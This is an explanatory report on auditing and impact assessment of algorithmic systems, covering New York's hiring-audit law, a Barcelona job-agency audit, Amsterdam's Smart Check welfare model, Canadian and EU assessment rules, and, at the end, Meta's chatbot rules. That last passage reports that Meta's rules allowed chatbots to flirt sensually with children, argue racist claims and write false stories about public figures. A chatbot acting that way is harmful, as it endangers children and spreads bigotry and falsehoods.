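*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

The four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978, uses a ratio of 0.8 as its benchmark. Federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the benchmark "merely a rule of thumb".

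Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though laws against discrimination still apply and a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite the figure. The legal risk under federal law may be shrinking. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection on which the benchmark rests.

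Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. The law also places no duties on the vendors who build and maintain most of these tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

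### What employers have published

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers the way a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, some may have concluded that theirs falls outside the definition, and others may have put the report where nobody could find it. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers who comply but cannot tell how many don't.

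Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, all published by early November 2024. They counted each combination of tool and job as a separate audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, or about 2%. Part of the gap arises because the 53% counts audits rather than ratios, and an audit with dozens of ratios needs only one low one to be included. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing all women with all men.

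The published ratios probably make the tools look better than they are. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of the New York audit trade, draws on interviews with people who carry out these audits. According to Wright and colleagues' summary of the interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below four-fifths, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report containing ratios below four-fifths.

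Missing data also makes the published figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor excluded them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the impact ratios. Suppose that their example with 100 men and 100 women had another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27 and their impact ratio 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones.

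A company can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, because the law lets auditors pool applicants from several employers. Auditors may also use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, as they did in 16% of the reports. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which gives every group the same score on average, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

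### Who checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But it has relied on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software screened them have little reason to complain. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 potential problems, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city had the most trouble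 when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

The department promised improvements. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale, the law firm that published *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), told clients in November to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated employment decision tools.

### Seven stages in Barcelona

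Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send each employer a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

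TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditor how it matches and ranks candidates, or whether it had tested the platform for fairness. The platform may use a trained model or only search for the words an analyst types. Galdón-Clavell therefore divided the agency's work into seven stages and asked what could go wrong at each one and which records would show it.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What is missing |
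|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer sends a vacancy | It asks for needless experience or uses a gendered job title | Any set procedure for reviewing vacancies |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | One person makes every later judgement, without written criteria | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst picks search terms | Neutral-looking words favour one group | A record of the terms |
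| 4. The analyst searches TalentClue | The analyst filters by sex or age, or the matching is biased | A record of the filters used, and access to the matching logic |
| 5. TalentClue returns profiles | Some groups turn up less often | A record of who was left out |
| 6. The analyst chooses a shortlist | The choice is inconsistent or biased | The reasons for each decision |
| 7. The employer chooses | The employer discriminates | Systematic data on the outcome |

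The most troubling finding is at stage 4, where TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. Nobody records when they do, so an analyst could exclude every woman from a search without leaving a record. The auditor didn't need to see the matching logic to find this, because the filters are on the analysts' screens. The map doesn't show that any analyst has misused the filters.

The vendor's secrecy explains only some of the missing information. Even if TalentClue published its matching logic, an investigator couldn't find out which search terms an analyst used in 2019. Barcelona Activa could record its own search terms, filters and reasons without TalentClue's help, and it could ask employers whom they hired.

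### Where women fell behind

For vacancies paying between €15,000 and €24,000 a year, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of the women's entries and 9.45% of the men's. Dividing the first by the second gives the impact ratio:

7.43% ÷ 9.45% = 0.786

About 74 of every 1,000 entries for women were shortlisted, compared with 95 of every 1,000 for men. The ratio between these rates is just under the four-fifths benchmark. Women would have reached it at a rate of 7.56%, or 13 more shortlistings per 10,000 entries. The gap of about 20 per 1,000 matters more than which side of 0.8 the ratio falls on.

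| Entries | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

(The rates in the bottom row give 0.78, but Galdón-Clavell reports 0.77. Both are below the benchmark.)

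Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work and worse in other work. From the youngest group to the oldest, the ratios are 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77. The gap is widest among the oldest candidates in the data, but it does not grow steadily with age, although she describes it as growing.

The largest difference was in real estate and architecture, where women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Those shares imply that a matched woman was about 0.46 times as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted. In 15 of the 20 sectors, though, women's share did not change significantly between matching and shortlisting, and in healthcare it rose.

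Women's profiles were also matched to lower-paid vacancies, with an average minimum salary of €16,492 compared with €17,639 for men. The gap is partly due to women and men working in different sectors, but women were matched to lower pay within 15 of the 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of those.

Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, based on 285 entries and a shortlisting rate that works out to ten of them. Galdón-Clavell rightly treats this as only indicative. She adds that the agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers, but it forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' entries. At that rate, one or two of the 285 entries would be forwarded, so zero is not very surprising.

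### Would a New York audit have passed the system?

Women were 51.5% of the candidates registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to these totals, "such as those mandated under NYC Local Law 144", would find no discrimination.

The totals do pass the benchmark. They are shares of a group, whereas New York uses selection rates, but the impact ratio can be calculated from the shares. Women's share of hires was 49.8 ÷ 51.5 = 0.967 times their share of registrations, and men's was 50.2 ÷ 48.5 = 1.035 times theirs. Dividing 0.967 by 1.035 gives an impact ratio of 0.93. However, this ratio is only as reliable as the hiring records, and the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

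A New York auditor would not have used the hiring total anyway. The law concerns which candidates the tool moves forward, whereas hiring in Barcelona also depends on the analyst and on the employer, who makes the final choice. The nearest equivalent is the share of profiles that TalentClue returns out of all those it could have returned. Nobody recorded who was left out, so an auditor could not have calculated that share from the agency's records and might have used test data instead.

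Suppose the auditor had treated the shortlist as the tool's selection instead. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. Galdón-Clavell does not report the rates for each sex and year, but they can be estimated if the two groups were roughly equal in size.

| Year | Men (estimate) | Women (estimate) | Impact ratio |
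|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 21.3% | 14.8% | 0.69 |
| 2022 | 9.7% | 8.4% | 0.87 |

On this reading, an audit that only compared women with men would have shown a ratio well below 0.8 in 2017 and an acceptable one in 2022. The 2017 gap would have been visible without a breakdown by salary or age.

In New York, there might also have been no audit. Barcelona's analysts choose the search terms, read the profiles and make the shortlist, so an employer working the same way in New York could argue that the software never outweighs human judgement. Someone could reply that the software alone determines which profiles the analysts never see. Under Local Law 144, the employer would be the first to decide which argument is right, and quite possibly no one else would review that decision.

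Galdón-Clavell is plainly right about what the law leaves out. It does not require figures on age, so the findings about older women and people over 55 would not appear. Nor does it require separate figures by salary or working hours. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) adds that the city's worked example seems to merge data from different positions and even different employers. Suppose a warehouse shortlists 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and an office shortlists 30 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. In each, the group that does worse has a ratio of 0.75. When the data are merged, 70 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women are shortlisted, and the ratio is 1.

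New York's rules would have required a breakdown by race and ethnicity, which the Barcelona agency couldn't provide because the closest information it has is country of origin. The shortlisting rate was 10.27% for Spanish candidates, 5.80% for those from elsewhere in the EU and 6.48% for those from outside it, giving ratios to the Spanish rate of 0.565 and 0.631. These are lower than any of the ratios for women in the table, but the data don't cover candidates' command of Spanish or Catalan, or whether employers recognise their qualifications.

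Nobody tested the tool, so the comparison also can't show what such a test would have missed. The share of women among those hired is a result of the whole process, including employers' decisions. Galdón-Clavell compares a single total for that process with a detailed breakdown of it, and the breakdown is clearly better. Someone with an analyst's account could have tested TalentClue itself, with only black-box access, by entering pairs of profiles identical except for sex, running the same searches and comparing the rankings. A difference would have suggested that the software was a cause, while finding none would have made the analysts and the vacancies more likely causes.

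### What the records cannot separate

The data don't include candidates' skills, work experience or qualifications for a particular job. If the men matched to architecture jobs had more relevant experience than the women, a fair analyst would have shortlisted more of them. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that her results show unequal outcomes but not how much the applicant pool, the platform and the analysts each contributed to them.

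The data do include education, which suggests one possible cause of the gap between the sexes. People with degrees and other higher qualifications were shortlisted 40–42% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women made up about 60% of the candidates in several of the higher categories but only 37% of those with a secondary certificate. Some of the gap could therefore be a penalty for being overqualified that affects more women than men. Comparing women and men with the same level of education would help to test this, but the published results don't do so.

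Candidates' own preferences are another possible explanation. Galdón-Clavell rules them out for full-time jobs, arguing that analysts, not candidates, decide who is matched to a vacancy. But one of her charts gives salary bands for the "role applied to". If people do apply for particular jobs, or tell the agency what hours they want, their preferences could affect who is matched and who is shortlisted.

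People over 55 make up 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force, but none appear in the entries. On its own, this is weak evidence of discrimination, because prejudice among employers or analysts would probably still leave a few older candidates in five years of records, at least at registration. A total of zero looks more like an age limit in the system or a rule someone applied when preparing the data, and Galdón-Clavell lists both kinds of explanation. The finding is a good reason to ask the agency, which could check whether anyone over 55 registered during those years.

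Some of the paper's numbers don't fit together. It states that 24% of records lack gender information, but also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would account for at least 480,000 of the 497,000. The overall shortlisting rate for men, 11.89%, is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so either many entries must have had no salary recorded or the rates must have different bases. The paper also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of the 242 non-EU candidates, which is less than one person. There may be innocent explanations, such as mixing counts of people with counts of entries, but readers can't check them without the data.

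The significance tests also make the main gaps between men and women look more certain than they are, because they treat each entry as a separate observation, although one candidate may account for dozens. Still, with hundreds of thousands of entries, those gaps are unlikely to be pure chance.

Galdón-Clavell also has a commercial interest in the subject, because she founded and runs Eticas, which audits algorithms. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a tool she and a colleague built to help employers comply with Local Law 144. Her interest is a reason to look closely at her recommendation that employers monitor their systems continuously, with help from outside evaluators, though it doesn't make the ratios wrong. An EU research project funded the Barcelona work, under terms that restricted the audit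 to bias and fairness.

### One audit or continuous monitoring

The change between 2017 and 2022 is the best argument for monitoring. A single audit would have found either a serious gap or a modest one, depending on the year. No recorded retraining of the software or deliberate reform explains the difference.

The drop in shortlisting for everyone can't fully explain why the gap narrowed, though Galdón-Clavell warns that it might. The overall rate halved, which by itself would have cut the gap from 6.5 points to about 3.3, but the gap fell to 1.3, so women did catch up in relative terms. It is still unknown whether analysts became fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies changed.

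Annual audits would have picked up this trend if someone had kept them. But in New York, Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some employers or auditors erased the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of annual audits, which would be a cheaper remedy than continuous monitoring.

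Monitoring has an advantage when something changes suddenly, for example if TalentClue alters its ranking in March and the next audit is in December. But it is limited to what the agency records. A monthly chart of shortlisting rates would show a drop for women, but the agency would have to guess the cause unless it also kept the search terms and filters. An agency that checks 20 sectors, several age groups and three salary bands every month will also get false alarms by chance, so it would need to decide in advance which changes to investigate.

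Vendors and deployers would also have to share data. The EU AI Act makes the vendor responsible for monitoring a product after sale, but the deployer has the figures on who gets shortlisted. The Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools now apply from December 2027.

### When the vendor holds the missing piece

Barcelona's difficulty with TalentClue is common. According to Wright and colleagues, employers in New York and the auditors they hire typically have no direct access to the vendor's software or training data. The published audits seldom mention how much access the auditor had.

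In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked across many industries for work on what they call system integration audits, which examine how an AI system's parts, users and surroundings work together. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58, about 12% of which concerned hiring. Only a quarter of the 58 discussed any involvement by outside vendors, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, relying on people inside the organisation who already had access.

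Two examples show how limited access can narrow an audit. Auditors of the drug company AstraZeneca found that outside partners had supplied some of its training data and models, which limited what either the company or the auditors could examine. Auditors of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, examined only one product, partly because they could not get access to the others.

The review doesn't measure how often vendors refuse access. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose a way of auditing but never apply it to a real system, and a paper that doesn't mention vendors may be about a product that has none. The review has better evidence that access shapes what auditors choose to examine. Auditors who study only what they can reach may write accurate reports that omit whatever caused the harm.

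Other industries have allowed inspection despite trade secrets. Davis and colleagues point to medical devices, where an international audit programme gives regulators full access to the systems they audit. For hiring software, Galdón-Clavell proposes that public agencies buy only from vendors that give them access to documentation, test results and operational data. An agency has the most leverage before it signs, when the vendor still wants the sale. Barcelona Activa would have less, because it would be asking after years of using the product.

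## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: impact assessment put to the test

Unlike Barcelona's job agency, which could not see how its vendor's software ranked people, Amsterdam could inspect Smart Check, a model it built itself to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. The city chose a kind of model that people can read, tested it for bias, consulted welfare recipients and gave reporters the model's code. It also wrote several impact assessments, which are structured accounts of whom a system may affect and how, usually written before the system is used. The city still cancelled the project in November 2023, and those involved still disagree about whether the process succeeded.

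Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated what happened. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the reporters' calculations.

### A model that people can read

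When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and this can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It expected this to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

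The model is an explainable boosting machine, which calculates how much each characteristic of an applicant contributes to the score and adds these amounts up. Anyone who has the model can see how much a person's assets or number of addresses raised the score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics and sent applications scoring above 0.56 to investigators. Its designers left out sex and nationality, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin.

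Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. An assessor could have spotted two problems with this data without seeing the model's internals. More than half of the past cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model was likely to flag too many. The city also admitted that staff had some freedom in interpreting the label.

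### What the clients' council objected to

In late 2021 the project team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. After two more meetings, the council called on the city to stop the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council argued in a March 2022 letter that treating year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and that processing everyone's data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

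The team removed year of birth and some other characteristics, then continued with the project. These changes partly addressed the first objection but did not address the third. Using fewer characteristics reduced the intrusion a little, but the model would still screen every applicant.

Amsterdam wrote in its own paperwork that applicants fill in 95% of applications unclearly or incompletely, according to *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of ten Dutch cities for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Bagchi asks why the city did not tackle that problem first, since doing so might have made the algorithm unnecessary.

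### Four ways to count a wrongful flag

The city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then rechecked the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
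| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups.

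No model that makes mistakes could have equalised all four. Dividing the second row by the third shows that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants in this data did not need investigating, compared with 53% of Dutch ones. Even if the city had succeeded completely and the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 35% chance of being flagged (14 ÷ 40.3), compared with 26% for a Dutch one (14 ÷ 53.0). The 40% and 53% depend on investigators' judgements. If investigators were stricter with non-Dutch applicants, the true difference between the groups was smaller.

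### Correcting the bias

The team also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers were biased the other way, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigating. This weakened the link in the training data between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. Before the change, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and afterwards the rates were almost the same.

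| Who was wrongly flagged more often? | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, old applications | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost no difference | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The team corrected only for nationality. The reporters later found that the model had been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents even before the reweighting, which widened the gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

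In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who was advising the city, did not. He warned that treating migrants equally as a group would not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

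### What only the pilot showed

In spring and summer 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. According to the reporters, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking the right ones. The biases by nationality and sex both reversed.

The city could have foreseen the excess of flags from the training data and reduced it by raising the 0.56 threshold. The reversal appeared only in use. The city had already corrected the model before piloting it, so nobody could have found the reversal by examining the model alone. It may have occurred because the applicants had changed since 2022, or because investigators judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences.

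Chance could also explain the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, though the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts can't be right if they use the same baseline, because more investigations with the same success rate mean more people investigated for nothing. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, which left no group of applicants for a direct comparison. A city that randomly sent half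 its applications to caseworkers would not have had this problem.

The readable model also helped its users less than the designers had hoped. The designers feared that a risk score would sway investigators, so they showed them only a yes or no and the factors behind it. Bagchi reports that the city's evaluation found investigators did not use those factors to guide their work.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot because he could not rule out discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

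### Success or failure?

This was arguably a success, because Amsterdam's officials found a fault through their own small trial and gave up four years of work because of it. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and it suspended the model only after reporters had examined it.

The critics reply that the city should not have run a live trial. The Participation Council had rejected the project a year earlier. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected city council, told the reporters that councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and that officials were informing them, not asking for a vote. Amsterdam's court of audit concluded in 2023 that the city's leaders were leaving others to make hard political decisions about whether to use particular algorithms.

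If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would probably have adopted Smart Check despite the Participation Council's objection to screening everyone. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the team could continue after the reweighting because the model was fair. When the pilot went badly, he and others wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The process tested the model fairly but never included a decision about its purpose. The Participation Council may still have been wrong about that purpose, and elected politicians may overrule an advisory body, but here they had no chance to decide before the pilot.

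Stopping the model did not end the bias either. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

The Participation Council is gone too. The mayor and aldermen proposed abolishing it in December 2023, according to the municipality's published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Municipal rules bar its former members from the current advisory council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The same rule applies to the current council's own former members, so it may just be a way to bring in new people. Even so, the welfare recipients with the most experience of questioning an algorithm cannot sit on the council that would hear about a future one.

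### How Canada scores an impact

Canada's federal government turns an impact assessment into a number, and the number determines what a department must do. Departments have to fill in a questionnaire before they use a system that makes or supports decisions about people. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, scores it as follows:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The total is the raw impact score.
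2. It answers 41 questions about how it will reduce those risks, worth up to 77 points. The total is the mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department takes 15% off the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives one of four impact levels.

A department can answer most of the assessment without access to the model's internals. Questions about the data and the impact on people account for 107 of the 169 risk points, while questions about the algorithm account for only 15.

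| Level | Score | Outside experts who must review the system | May the system decide alone? | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Yes | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | Yes | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | No, a person makes the final decision | The department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | No, a person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

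The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The approval rules may therefore be stricter now. Human involvement and outside review still increase with the level, as do other duties. In the 2023 text, for example, staff need no training at Level I, must complete courses at Level III, and must repeat them at Level IV.

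Suppose a department plans a system that screens benefit claims, and its raw score is 90. That is 53.3% of 169, or Level III. Its mitigation score is 62 out of 77, or 80.5%, so it earns the deduction:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45.3%

The system is now at Level II. With one fewer mitigation point, the department would have scored 79.2% and received no deduction, and the system would be at Level III. The 2023 duties require a person to make the final decision on each claim at Level III but not at Level II.

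The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, but this can matter near the top of the scale. A system with a raw score of 88% falls to 74.8%, which moves it from "very high" impact to "high" and removes the need for a second outside expert.

Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67, or 87%, and earn the full deduction. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This denies it credit for safeguards it can't describe, but it also means that a department whose vendor refuses to explain its software could end up with a lower risk score than one whose vendor explains it openly.

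### The European version

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers, not vendors, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using certain high-risk systems. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. Barcelona's job agency would have to carry one out for a high-risk recruitment tool, but a private employer that provides no public services would not. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt.

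The assessment must contain:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system, and for what purpose
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people may suffer, given what the vendor has disclosed
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

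The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, using a template from the EU's AI Office. If the deployer has already covered some of this in a data protection impact assessment, which European privacy law requires for high-risk uses of personal data, the new assessment supplements it. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2027, along with the other duties for such systems.

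Smart Check would almost certainly have fallen under Article 27, because the Act classifies systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for welfare as high-risk. Amsterdam had already done most of what the article requires. To comply, the city would have named the groups at risk and described the checks by staff, and it would probably still have gone ahead with the pilot. Deployers must update an assessment when one of its elements changes, but somebody has to notice the change first. Smart Check ended because of emergent bias, meaning bias that arises once people use a system, and Deman (2026) argues that the Act leaves a regulatory gap around this kind of bias. Article 27 also gives affected people no right to stop a project.

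### When assessors grade themselves

In Canada, the EU and Amsterdam, the organisation that wants to use a system also assesses it. Its staff may play down risks to get approval, or may fill in the form honestly but miss the problem. Supporters of impact assessment usually reply that outsiders can correct this if the organisation publishes the document, involves the people affected, or submits to independent review.

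Publishing impact assessments helps only if organisations carry them out. Bagchi asked the ten largest Dutch cities for every impact assessment and bias analysis of the algorithms they had used since 2022 to profile people or detect fraud in welfare and law enforcement. Only Amsterdam, Groningen, Nijmegen and Utrecht supplied documents in time, covering eleven algorithms. Tilburg used such algorithms but had no assessments. Two cities said they had no such algorithms, and the other three each took more than six months to respond, too late for the study.

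Many of the assessments Bagchi did receive were thin. Cities must ask their data protection officer for advice, but the documents often didn't show what the officer had said, and sometimes didn't show whether anyone had asked. Cities hardly ever tested whether an algorithm achieved its goals. Smart Check's assessment based the city's legal authority on a general task in welfare law, although it also stated that the law describes this task only in outline. Bits of Freedom campaigns against much of this technology, and eleven algorithms are a small sample, but it is on record that documents were missing.

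De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amsterdam had tried something similar with DIAfragma, which searched existing records for people who might qualify for income support. That project's good intentions did not guarantee a better assessment. According to the minutes of an ethics session, staff conceded that they were still looking for a legal basis and were running ahead of the law.

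Published documents also go out of date. Before the pilot, the city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the national Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff. Both claims were still there after the entry was edited in September 2025, almost two years after the cancellation, although the algorithm was labelled as out of use.

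Participation improved Smart Check. Welfare recipients identified a discriminatory variable before the bias tests of May 2022, and the team removed it. The recipients could identify it without technical access because staff had explained the purpose, data and variables to them in detail. But they had no influence when they stopped suggesting changes and asked the city to abandon the idea. A city that wanted to give such a body more power could require elected councillors to vote publicly whenever it objects. Politicians would still decide, but they would have to respond to each objection with a vote.

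Independent review has the best record of finding faults. When the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Netherlands Court of Audit, examined nine government algorithms in 2022, six failed to meet its standards. Canada builds review into its process. Under its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts first check the department's answers against the evidence, and the department must resolve any discrepancies before the review continues. The experts see the model "where possible". The department chooses the experts and may pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. The department must publish their report or a summary before the system goes live.

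But the department's own score decides whether this review takes place. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage a claims workload show a raw score of 30 and Level I. The department therefore did not have to get the system peer reviewed or notify the people whose claims it handled. The score may well be right, but if an official had answered a few questions wrongly, the rules would not have required an expert to check. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* partly address this problem by listing systems that must always undergo an assessment. They also provide for an expert audit, a supervisory authority and a way for people to complain.

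## Meta's chatbot rules: what internal and published documents reveal

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, kept its chatbot rules confidential, whereas Amsterdam wrote its impact assessments knowing that regulators and reporters might read them. In August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported that Meta's rules allowed the chatbots, among other things, to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.

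### What the rules allowed and who approved them

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and defined which chatbot behaviours staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. According to the Reuters report, published by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a chatbot could flirt with a child and praise the child's looks, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules banned hate speech but let a chatbot argue, on request, that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also write false stories about public figures if it added that the stories were untrue.

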